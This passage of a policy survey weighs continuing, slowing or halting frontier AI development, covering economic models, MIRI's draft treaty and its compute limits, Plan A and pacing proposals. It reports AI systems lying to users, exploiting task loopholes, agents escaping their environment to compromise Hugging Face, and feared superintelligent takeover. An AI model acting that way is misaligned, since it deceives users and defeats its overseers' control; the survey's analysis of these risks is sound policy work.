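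That cost includes whatever people lose through the delay itself and any danger from other sources in the meantime. It also includes the chance that a temporary stop becomes permanent. If that chance is q, waiting is worth

½ × [(1 − q) × 98 + q × 70] + ½ × 70 = 84 − 14q

This is above 79 as long as q is below 36 percent. So if waiting had no other downside, it would be worthwhile even with a one-in-three chance of never restarting. Grace believes the chance is low, but on these numbers her conclusion doesn't depend on that.

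The answer is much more sensitive to the value of a permanent stop, on which people disagree deeply.

| Value of stopping for good | Best choice without learning | Value without learning | Value after learning | What learning is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Go ahead | 79 | 79 | 0 |
| 70 | Go ahead | 79 | 84 | 5 |
| 79 | Either | 79 | 88.5 | 9.5 |
| 90 | Stop | 90 | 94 | 4 |

Evidence is worth most to people who are undecided. In the top row, learning is worth nothing because going ahead is better even at a 40 percent risk. In the bottom row, stopping is the default, and the value of learning comes from the chance of finding that it is safe to start again.

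The evidence also has to be reliable. Suppose a safety test gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time. After a good result, the average risk is 9.6 percent and going ahead is worth 90.4. After a bad result, the average risk is 32.4 percent and going ahead is worth 67.6, slightly less than stopping. The test raises the expected value by only 1.2, from 79 to 80.2. If it were right less than about 74 percent of the time, it would add nothing, because even a bad result wouldn't justify stopping. The need to learn more is therefore a weak argument for a pause unless someone can say what people would learn and which result would change the decision. A pause could also help by making AI safer, but nobody has measured how productive safety research would be.

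### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

The example assumes that people can learn the risk by waiting, but they learn about some technologies mainly by using them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, people can never reduce the level of a technology, so learning by doing can leave the world stuck with more of something harmful. Learning by waiting delays the benefits if the technology turns out to be good.

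A firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period, and a regulator can tax it, cap it or do both. The technology is either good for society, so more of it is better, or bad, so more is worse. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. Suppose society would gain 10 if the technology is good and lose 10 if it is bad, while the firm would gain 10 or lose only 2. Society should go ahead only if the chance that the technology is good is above one half, but the firm wants to go ahead whenever that chance is above one sixth.

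The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how willing it is to take risks, so it looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a cap on how far the firm can take the technology achieves this, if the cap changes as evidence comes in. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the point where it would stop if it were in charge, using only what it knows. The firm pays nothing below the cap.

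The proof starts with the case where the firm has no private knowledge. The regulator then can't do better than control the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee more than direct control would achieve. The speed limit never does worse than direct control. If the firm goes up to the cap, the result is the same, and if it stops short, it has seen bad news or expects news worth waiting for. In the example, a firm that prefers to hold back must put the chance that the technology is good below one sixth. Society needs that chance to be at least one half before going ahead, so it would want to hold back too. Most of the proof extends this reasoning over many periods.

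The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both offers the best guarantee and is one the regulator would never want to replace. Other policies can offer an equally good guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later find that it could improve on them. A firm that expected this might slow down or speed up just to influence the next rule.

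The theorems support a cap on development but don't determine how strict it should be. The rule could range from a cap that never rises, which is a halt, to one so high that no firm reaches it, which leaves the present course unchanged. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of limit, and of who sets it, to democratic debate. Their result also depends on a regulator who can measure how far a technology has advanced and enforce the cap completely. Their model has only one firm, so no rival abroad can ignore the rule. Harm in the model is a loss in each period, whereas an existential catastrophe would end the learning. The regulator is also cautious, because it maximises the worst-case result, and one willing to trust the firm's judgement might choose a looser rule.

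They think the 2023 letter looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The point about learning is fair, but the lack of significant harm is weaker evidence than it seems. If the danger comes only with superintelligence, the years before it will be fairly harmless whether the final risk is 2 percent or 40 percent, so getting through them does little to show which it is.

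Other economists have reached opposite conclusions about speed, depending on which kind of learning they assume. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), society learns about the risks of misuse as time passes. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Faster improvement brings larger benefits, but it also increases what society would lose if the technology turned out to be harmful after every industry had come to depend on it. Firms adopt the technology at the wrong pace because they ignore part of the damage, and a single rule for all sectors usually isn't enough to correct this.

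In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Gans assumes that regulators discover harms only when people use AI in the real world. Under that assumption, delay reveals nothing about harms, and adopting AI sooner brings both the benefits and the warnings forward. The case for early adoption is stronger if people can withdraw the technology once they see the harm. Gans accepts that AI may have consequences that are hard to undo. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends many small experiments over a pause, so that harms appear while people can still limit them.

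The earlier example shows how safe such an experiment would have to be. Suppose a trial reveals whether the risk of a full launch is 2 or 40 percent, but carries a fraction f of that risk, in addition to the risk of launching later. If f is below one third, the trial's expected value of about 84 − 15f is higher than the 79 from launching without a trial. A trial in one hospital or one bank should easily be safe enough, but a trial of a superintelligence might not be, because a system that could escape during the trial would carry most of the danger of a full launch.

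Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must test it in a controlled setting, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. They find that this policy achieves the best outcome for society. A tax on expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes.

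Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, is mainly concerned with how quickly businesses and the public adopt AI, which is a separate question from whether a company should create a much more capable system. A regulator could follow Gans on chatbots in schools, where bad results are visible and a school can stop using them, but be far stricter about training runs that might produce a system nobody could switch off.

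### Who has to produce the evidence?

Different laws already put the burden in different places. Since 1938, US drug makers have had to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence on the sedative thalidomide. It never went on general sale in the United States, but in other countries it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. The rule also does harm when it delays good medicines. Beta-blockers reached American heart patients years after British ones, and some Americans probably died because of the delay.

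The chemicals law of 1976 did the reverse. It left about 62,000 existing substances on the market and required the Environmental Protection Agency to show that one was dangerous before restricting it. The agency spent ten years building its case against asbestos, but in 1991 a court threw out most of the ban. The agency didn't complete another ban until 2024, and that one covered only the kind of asbestos that companies still imported.

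Requiring regulators to have strong evidence before they act can also make it harder for them to act once they have it. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that US agencies put off rules on fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars because they needed a great deal of information to justify them. While the agencies waited, these young industries consolidated and gained enough political influence to resist regulation by the time the evidence was good enough. AI companies have grown much faster than any of those industries did.

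There is also little time to gather evidence. In January 2026, Dario Amodei proposed starting with transparency laws and tightening the rules as evidence came in. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accepts that laws are hard to undo and that premature ones can become safety theatre, but points out that Amodei also expected powerful AI within one or two years. If it takes a year to pass a transparency law, another to gather evidence under it and a third to pass a binding law, the binding law arrives after three years, which is too late.

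Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments build the capacity to act before they know whether they will need it. They think the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh the risks, so they aren't arguing for stopping. But they also think that if governments wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. In the terms of the example, they would give up a little now to keep the choice between 98 and 70 open. That little is wasted if governments never use the capacity, and the capacity could do harm if they use it badly.

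Courts distinguish between having to produce evidence and having to persuade the judge. Governments could do the same with AI. Developers know far more about their own models than anyone else, so requiring them to test the models and publish the results takes much less work than asking an agency to find out from outside. Someone who thinks governments should have to justify every limit on AI can still support that requirement, because without the developers' evidence no government could justify even a well-founded limit.

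## What is the case for halting AI, and could a halt work?

Keeping a choice open is valuable only while people can still act on it. Supporters of a halt to AI development fear that nobody will recognise the last safe system until someone has built the next one. Their case has three premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe.
2. If one escapes human control, people won't get a second attempt.
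3. Nobody can count on better responses to arrive in time.

### The premises

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known defence of the first premise. They hold that a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers afterwards. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, only for people to invent sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence might likewise want something that only resembles what its developers rewarded, and would be able to get it.

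*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), also from MIRI, points to easier problems that remain unsolved. Users can still get models to produce content that developers forbid, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Some people who build these systems partly agree. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

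Companies hope that AI itself will do much of the missing research. Scher and colleagues answer that an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, and that a stronger one may already be untrustworthy. This shows only that the plan could fail. But the case for a halt requires much less certainty than the book's title expresses. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely. This is partly a value judgement, since someone who cared only about the life expectancy of people alive today might accept a larger risk.

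The second premise separates superintelligence from most dangerous technologies. So far, people have been able to recover when AI systems escaped. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. A superintelligence that had taken control would prevent such a recovery. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute whether any system could gain that much power, rather than whether people could take it back.

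Most of the defences that the policy of continuing depends on don't exist yet. Even if people built them, some weapons, possibly including engineered diseases, might remain far cheaper to use than to defend against. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three things that safe development depends on: progress in safety, good evaluation of risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back when necessary. A halt uses the third in case the first two, which the policy of continuing focuses on, come too late.

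These premises are a case against going ahead. To conclude that AI development should halt, one must also believe that a halt is possible and wouldn't lead to something worse.

### Four possible futures

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with three alternatives and rate each for four dangers, including what they call lock-in, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

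| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Light-touch regulation is close to the present course. Barnett and Scher reject it because companies would race one another, foreign governments would steal their models, and open release would give terrorists dangerous capabilities. They also think light-touch regulation can't last, since governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. A year and a half later, governments still mostly advise, so the arrangement has lasted through very fast progress, though that doesn't make it safe.

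In a national project, the US government would race to build superintelligence and use it to stop anyone else from building their own. Barnett and Scher list seven things that would have to go right, including keeping the lead, keeping the AI under control, and avoiding war and tyranny. If each had an independent 80 percent chance, all seven would succeed only 21 percent of the time. The real chances are unknown and surely not independent, but a plan with seven requirements needs each to be very likely.

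The last scenario comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. In it, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage any rival project that looks dangerous. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can disrupt a project before it gives the other side a decisive advantage. It would stop working if a dangerous system needed so few chips that a country could hide them.

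The ratings favour a halt partly because Barnett and Scher assume that the halt works. A halt that broke down would carry many of the dangers of the other scenarios. The low rating for war is also doubtful, because the treaty that MIRI proposed six months later permits military strikes on data centres. It is easier to accept Barnett and Scher's more modest request that governments build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, before deciding whether to use it.

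### What each proposal would stop, and for how long

People use the words "halt" and "pause" for proposals that differ greatly.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When the stop would end |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research that advances general AI | When the conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps after decades |
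| Plan A, July 2026 | AI above a ceiling that the United States and China raise together | Around 2040 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Progress in AI algorithms at the leading companies | When they can protect their models and research secrets from theft |

The Statement on Superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people, leaves open how to enforce its ban and how to tell whether the consensus it requires for lifting that ban exists. It would also allow companies to keep improving their systems up to an undefined point just short of superintelligence. The draft agreement would halt development much earlier, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

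Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence by about ten years. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, two governments agree to monitor each other's data centres and then let companies build better AI under a shared limit. In the mid-2030s they pause development when AI roughly matches the best human experts, and spend years using those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The plan therefore mostly controls the pace of AI development, and halts it near the end.

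Christiano's condition is the narrowest. Patel reports that Christiano fears that if a company built a very powerful AI and then held it back for safety, someone would steal it. The company could then no longer slow down, even if it saw its models going wrong. Better security would make it possible to stop later, though it wouldn't make superintelligence safe.

Some people support more than one of these proposals. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the AI Futures Project currently advises pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate either Plan A or the draft agreement. If China were determined to race regardless, the project advises that the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

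### How the draft agreement would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full treaty text of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council in which either could veto any decision. The treaty limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a computer performs to produce a model:

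- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty forbids the run, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

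To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The treaty uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit and requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach the lower limit in

10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) = about 630,000 seconds

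or just over a week, and the upper limit in two years. A cluster of 100,000 would reach the upper limit in under three hours, which is why the largest data centres come first.

The largest clusters are the easiest to find, because they use as much electricity as a small city. For smaller clusters, officials would rely on sales records, inspections and informers. New chips are easier to track, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. At each site, inspectors would check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster connections than running a model does.

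The treaty also restricts research, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in a week. The treaty therefore bans work on more efficient training and better AI chips. Agencies would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical.

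If someone breaks the rules, coalition members begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, including in countries that never joined. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

Some parts of the treaty would probably need rewriting. It gives countries 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, but according to the accompanying plan, locating the smallest ones would take two years. A more serious flaw is that surprise inspections require the council's unanimous consent, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, avoids this problem by letting an inspection proceed unless three quarters of its council objects.

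The draft has also become dated. It controls training much more tightly than the use of existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to advance AI research very far by themselves. If the leading companies are now close to automating that research, as *Pacing the Frontier* suggests, inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that such checks would be more invasive and might even become impossible.

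### Rivals who carry on

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland), partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Supporters of a halt accept much of this argument. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover everyone.

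Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that China might agree to a deal because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. But by the same reasoning, the United States has a motive to refuse, since it would be giving up its lead. Christiano's worry about theft weakens that motive, because a lead is worth less if a rival can steal the results. The lead also gives the United States too little time to solve the problem. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States could wait without a deal.

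### Going underground

A halt could also push development into secret projects. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country with two million H100-equivalents that hid the other 1.5 percent would still have 30,000, enough to reach the draft agreement's upper limit in about nine hours. The project argues that a model of that size is a long way from superintelligence. It calculates that producing an AI that could improve itself rapidly and give its owner a decisive advantage would take more than a decade with the hidden chips.

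That calculation depends on how efficient algorithms become, and this is where the two main proposals differ most. Plan A would make all AI research public so that everyone could see what the companies were doing. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader objected that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to classify such research, as they do with nuclear weapons research.

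Plan A's side replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant thought secrecy could endanger the deal itself. If only the American and Chinese governments had an efficient recipe, each could use it without the other finding out, and neither could trust the other to refrain. Publication would be worse because it would spread the recipe to everyone. Neither plan would last long after someone discovered such a recipe, but the draft agreement is at least meant to stop people from looking for one.

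### The jump when a halt ends

Another common objection is that AI could advance suddenly when a halt ends. While companies couldn't train larger models, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas. Once the halt ended, a developer could use all of these at once, and AI could improve as much in months as it otherwise would have in years. Gradual progress would give people more time to notice and correct problems.

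The size of the jump would depend on what the halt covers. If it capped only the size of training runs, and algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the same computing power would be 59,000 times as effective after ten years. If limits on research cut the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.3, it would be only 14 times as effective. The draft agreement limits research partly for this reason, and also lets the council cap chip production. Plan A holds back algorithms but lets the number of chips grow enormously, so a sudden discovery would do more damage under that plan. In the *AI 2040* discussion, one participant preferred to limit chips tightly while algorithms slowly improve, and guessed that in many cases this could gain 15 to 30 years.

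The objection is much weaker if governments end the halt deliberately, because they could raise the limit in small steps and test each new generation of AI before allowing the next. The danger is a treaty that collapses during a crisis, because every country would then have a reason to use its stored-up chips immediately.

### Surveillance

The draft agreement would require inspectors in private data centres, interviews with researchers and records of who buys powerful chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that an AI company racing to superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also note that much of this monitoring has precedents. The US nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than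 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites around the world.

That is far short of Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", and very few people own 16 H100s. But if algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would rather restrict the work of a few thousand specialists now, but they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. If some of them continued the research in secret, the coalition would later have to choose between intruding on many more people and giving up.

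### Lost benefits

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits. He says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Plan A's supporters reply that they would keep most of the benefits. As Rodriguez and Cox describe their scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans do paid work. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the abundance.

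That reply works only for Plan A. The draft agreement would preserve existing models and allow specialised ones for medicine or science, but people would go without whatever benefits more capable general systems could have brought, possibly for decades. How much that matters depends on the questions about longer lives and future generations on which Bostrom and his critics disagree.

### A halt that never ends, or ends too soon

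wolajacy gives a mechanism by which a pause could become permanent. In the short run, AI progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum. A pause would break the momentum, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive progress. "This means that a pause probably equals an AI winter," wolajacy writes, using the field's name for a long slump in funding.

Katja Grace thinks a permanent stop is unlikely, and she also objects to the attitude behind the fear of one. She argues that making an enormous sacrifice to keep the decision with the present generation makes sense only if later generations would be much less able to act for themselves. Two historical cases give some support to her view that a permanent stop is unlikely. Funding for AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in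 certain experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, replaced the pause with safety rules, and relaxed those rules within a few years as the work proved less dangerous than they had feared.

A treaty may be harder to end than a scientists' moratorium. The draft agreement has no expiry date, and either the United States or China could veto raising the limits. A government that benefited from the halt could keep it going long after most experts thought it safe to resume. This risk is a good reason to set the conditions for ending a halt before it starts, but the draft doesn't specify them.

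Plan A puts more weight on the risk that a halt would end too soon. Its main example is the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The 1972 treaty on missile defences lasted 30 years and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted 32. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. If a halt had a one-in-thirty chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 71 percent chance of lasting ten years, 36 percent of lasting thirty and 18 percent of lasting fifty. A plan that needs ten years is therefore much safer than one that needs fifty, provided that ten years is long enough to solve the problem. MIRI doubts that it is, and a member of the Plan A team has granted that the longer halt might be the better plan.

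### What past restraint shows

Human cloning is the most complete example of restraint. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep from an adult cell in 1996, and researchers in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries forbid anyone to clone a baby, and no one is known to have done it, even though the United Nations declaration against it is not binding and the United States has no federal ban. But cloning people offered little benefit. The Shanghai team needed 21 surrogate mothers to produce two monkeys, and no country feared that others would gain an advantage by cloning children. One person can also easily break such a norm. In a related case in 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. He was sent to prison, but the twins had already been born. Even one such violation would defeat a halt to superintelligence.

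Nuclear testing is a closer parallel to AI, because governments badly wanted to continue it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. About three quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

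The comprehensive ban of 1996 has never entered into force, but between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion. By 1996 the main powers had enough data to maintain their weapons without testing, so the ban required them to give up less. Detection had also improved, and the monitoring network built for the ban detected all six North Korean tests. An AI treaty might follow the same path, starting with the large training runs that inspectors can already detect and extending its limits as their methods improve. Stopping at the first step could repeat the mistake of 1963 by moving competition from large training runs into algorithms.

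Attempts to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons have succeeded more often than people expected in the 1960s. Only nine of nearly 200 countries have them today, and four of those, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, acquired them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. That is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but attempts to prevent superintelligence would have to succeed every time. Force has also worked only against weaker states. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but nobody has tried that against Russia or China, and threatening to bomb a Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war.

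The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for a halt. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

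Drawing on that experience, the draft agreement offers informers protection and asylum. Inspectors would also have an advantage because 100,000 chips and the power lines that feed them are harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine factory. A small team looking for a better algorithm would be much harder to find, since it needs little equipment and its work looks like ordinary computer science. The Soviet programme involved far more people and still stayed hidden for about fifteen years.

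## Can slowing down replace both continuing and halting?

A halt would have to cover every country, catch small teams working in secret and perhaps last for decades. Slowing down is easier to begin. A government can slow the companies in its own country while they keep training models, and a company can slow itself. Whether slowing down could replace a halt, or replace continuing on the present course, depends on how much time it gains and how much safer people can make AI in that time.

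### How supporters of the present course changed their minds

By September 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. A supporter of the continuing policy could have signed, because asking for a way to slow down doesn't commit anyone to using it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

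Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* says the employees' request depends on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, full automation would be seriously risky, and an option to slow down is a good way to handle that risk. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by the same writers, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but expresses less certainty about how much automation would speed AI up or how dangerous it would be. It still calls for governments to prepare, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

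In September Amodei went further, writing that "not just investing in risk prevention" but also slowing the growth of capabilities was now necessary, so that prevention had time to keep up. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

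He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way, and studying them would have taught people little about dangerous AI. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He expected the risk to fall greatly if slowing down gained an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities and companies spent that time on alignment. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

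On 30 November Amodei outlined US legislation to put this into practice. He gave three reasons for still rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His first two reasons also count against slowing down, though less strongly. Only the third clearly separates his position from the case for a halt, and it is the one his critics doubt most.

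### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI has stopped some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

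Anthropic has let in outside evaluators and has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that it is also delaying the first, longest stage of training its next model from November to January. Unlike OpenAI's halt, which was a response to something going wrong, these measures apply even when there is no known problem.

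Governments have agreed to much less. The White House accord of September commits six companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The commitments concern how carefully companies work and do not limit how fast they work. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

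### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

Amodei's main proposal for slowing AI is a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could still sell access to the model in the meantime.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a stricter version. Before a company uses any version of a new model internally for anything except safety testing, it has to file a digital fingerprint of that version with an auditor and wait. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if the company needed the new model to counter a harmful one. The company could go on training while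 it waited. Otherwise developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and new ideas would pile up until the wait ended.

A waiting period slows research only to the extent that the newest model is better than the one before it. Suppose better models double the speed of AI research every six months. A lab using a model two months out of date then works at about 79 percent of the speed the newest model would allow. If the speed doubles every two months, the same lag cuts it to 50 percent. The waiting period therefore has little effect while progress is steady and a large effect during an intelligence explosion, which might make it acceptable to people who doubt that an explosion is coming.

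The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland explains that this estimate generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

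### Limiting the computing power for research

A second way to slow AI is to limit how much computing power companies can use to make it more capable. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for improving capabilities.

Much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a company could label almost anything as safety work. To discourage this, the project would make companies publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety work. A company that used its safety allowance to build better models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the results less informative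 about its real models. A company could also evade the limits by asking a customer to generate training data and send it back, so auditors would have to check for that.

A later version, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), starts with disclosure. Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would verify the figures. In the paper's example report, a company uses 64 percent for capabilities research and 4 percent for other research. Larsen and Dean would then cap the share for capabilities research, for example at 15 percent.

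| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one model's first training stage six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 day wait | 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
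| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The six-week delay achieves so little because the company's other research continues during it. A cap on computing power gains more time because it limits research constantly, whichever model the researchers use.

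All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they aren't independent of one another. Li Gan's scenario, described below, uses a different model. In it, companies would have to do their research with 21-month-old AI models to delay AI by a year. That is far less delay per month of waiting than Gould and Bostock find, so the estimated delay depends heavily on how much newer AI models are assumed to speed up research.

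### Capping the risk and blocking models

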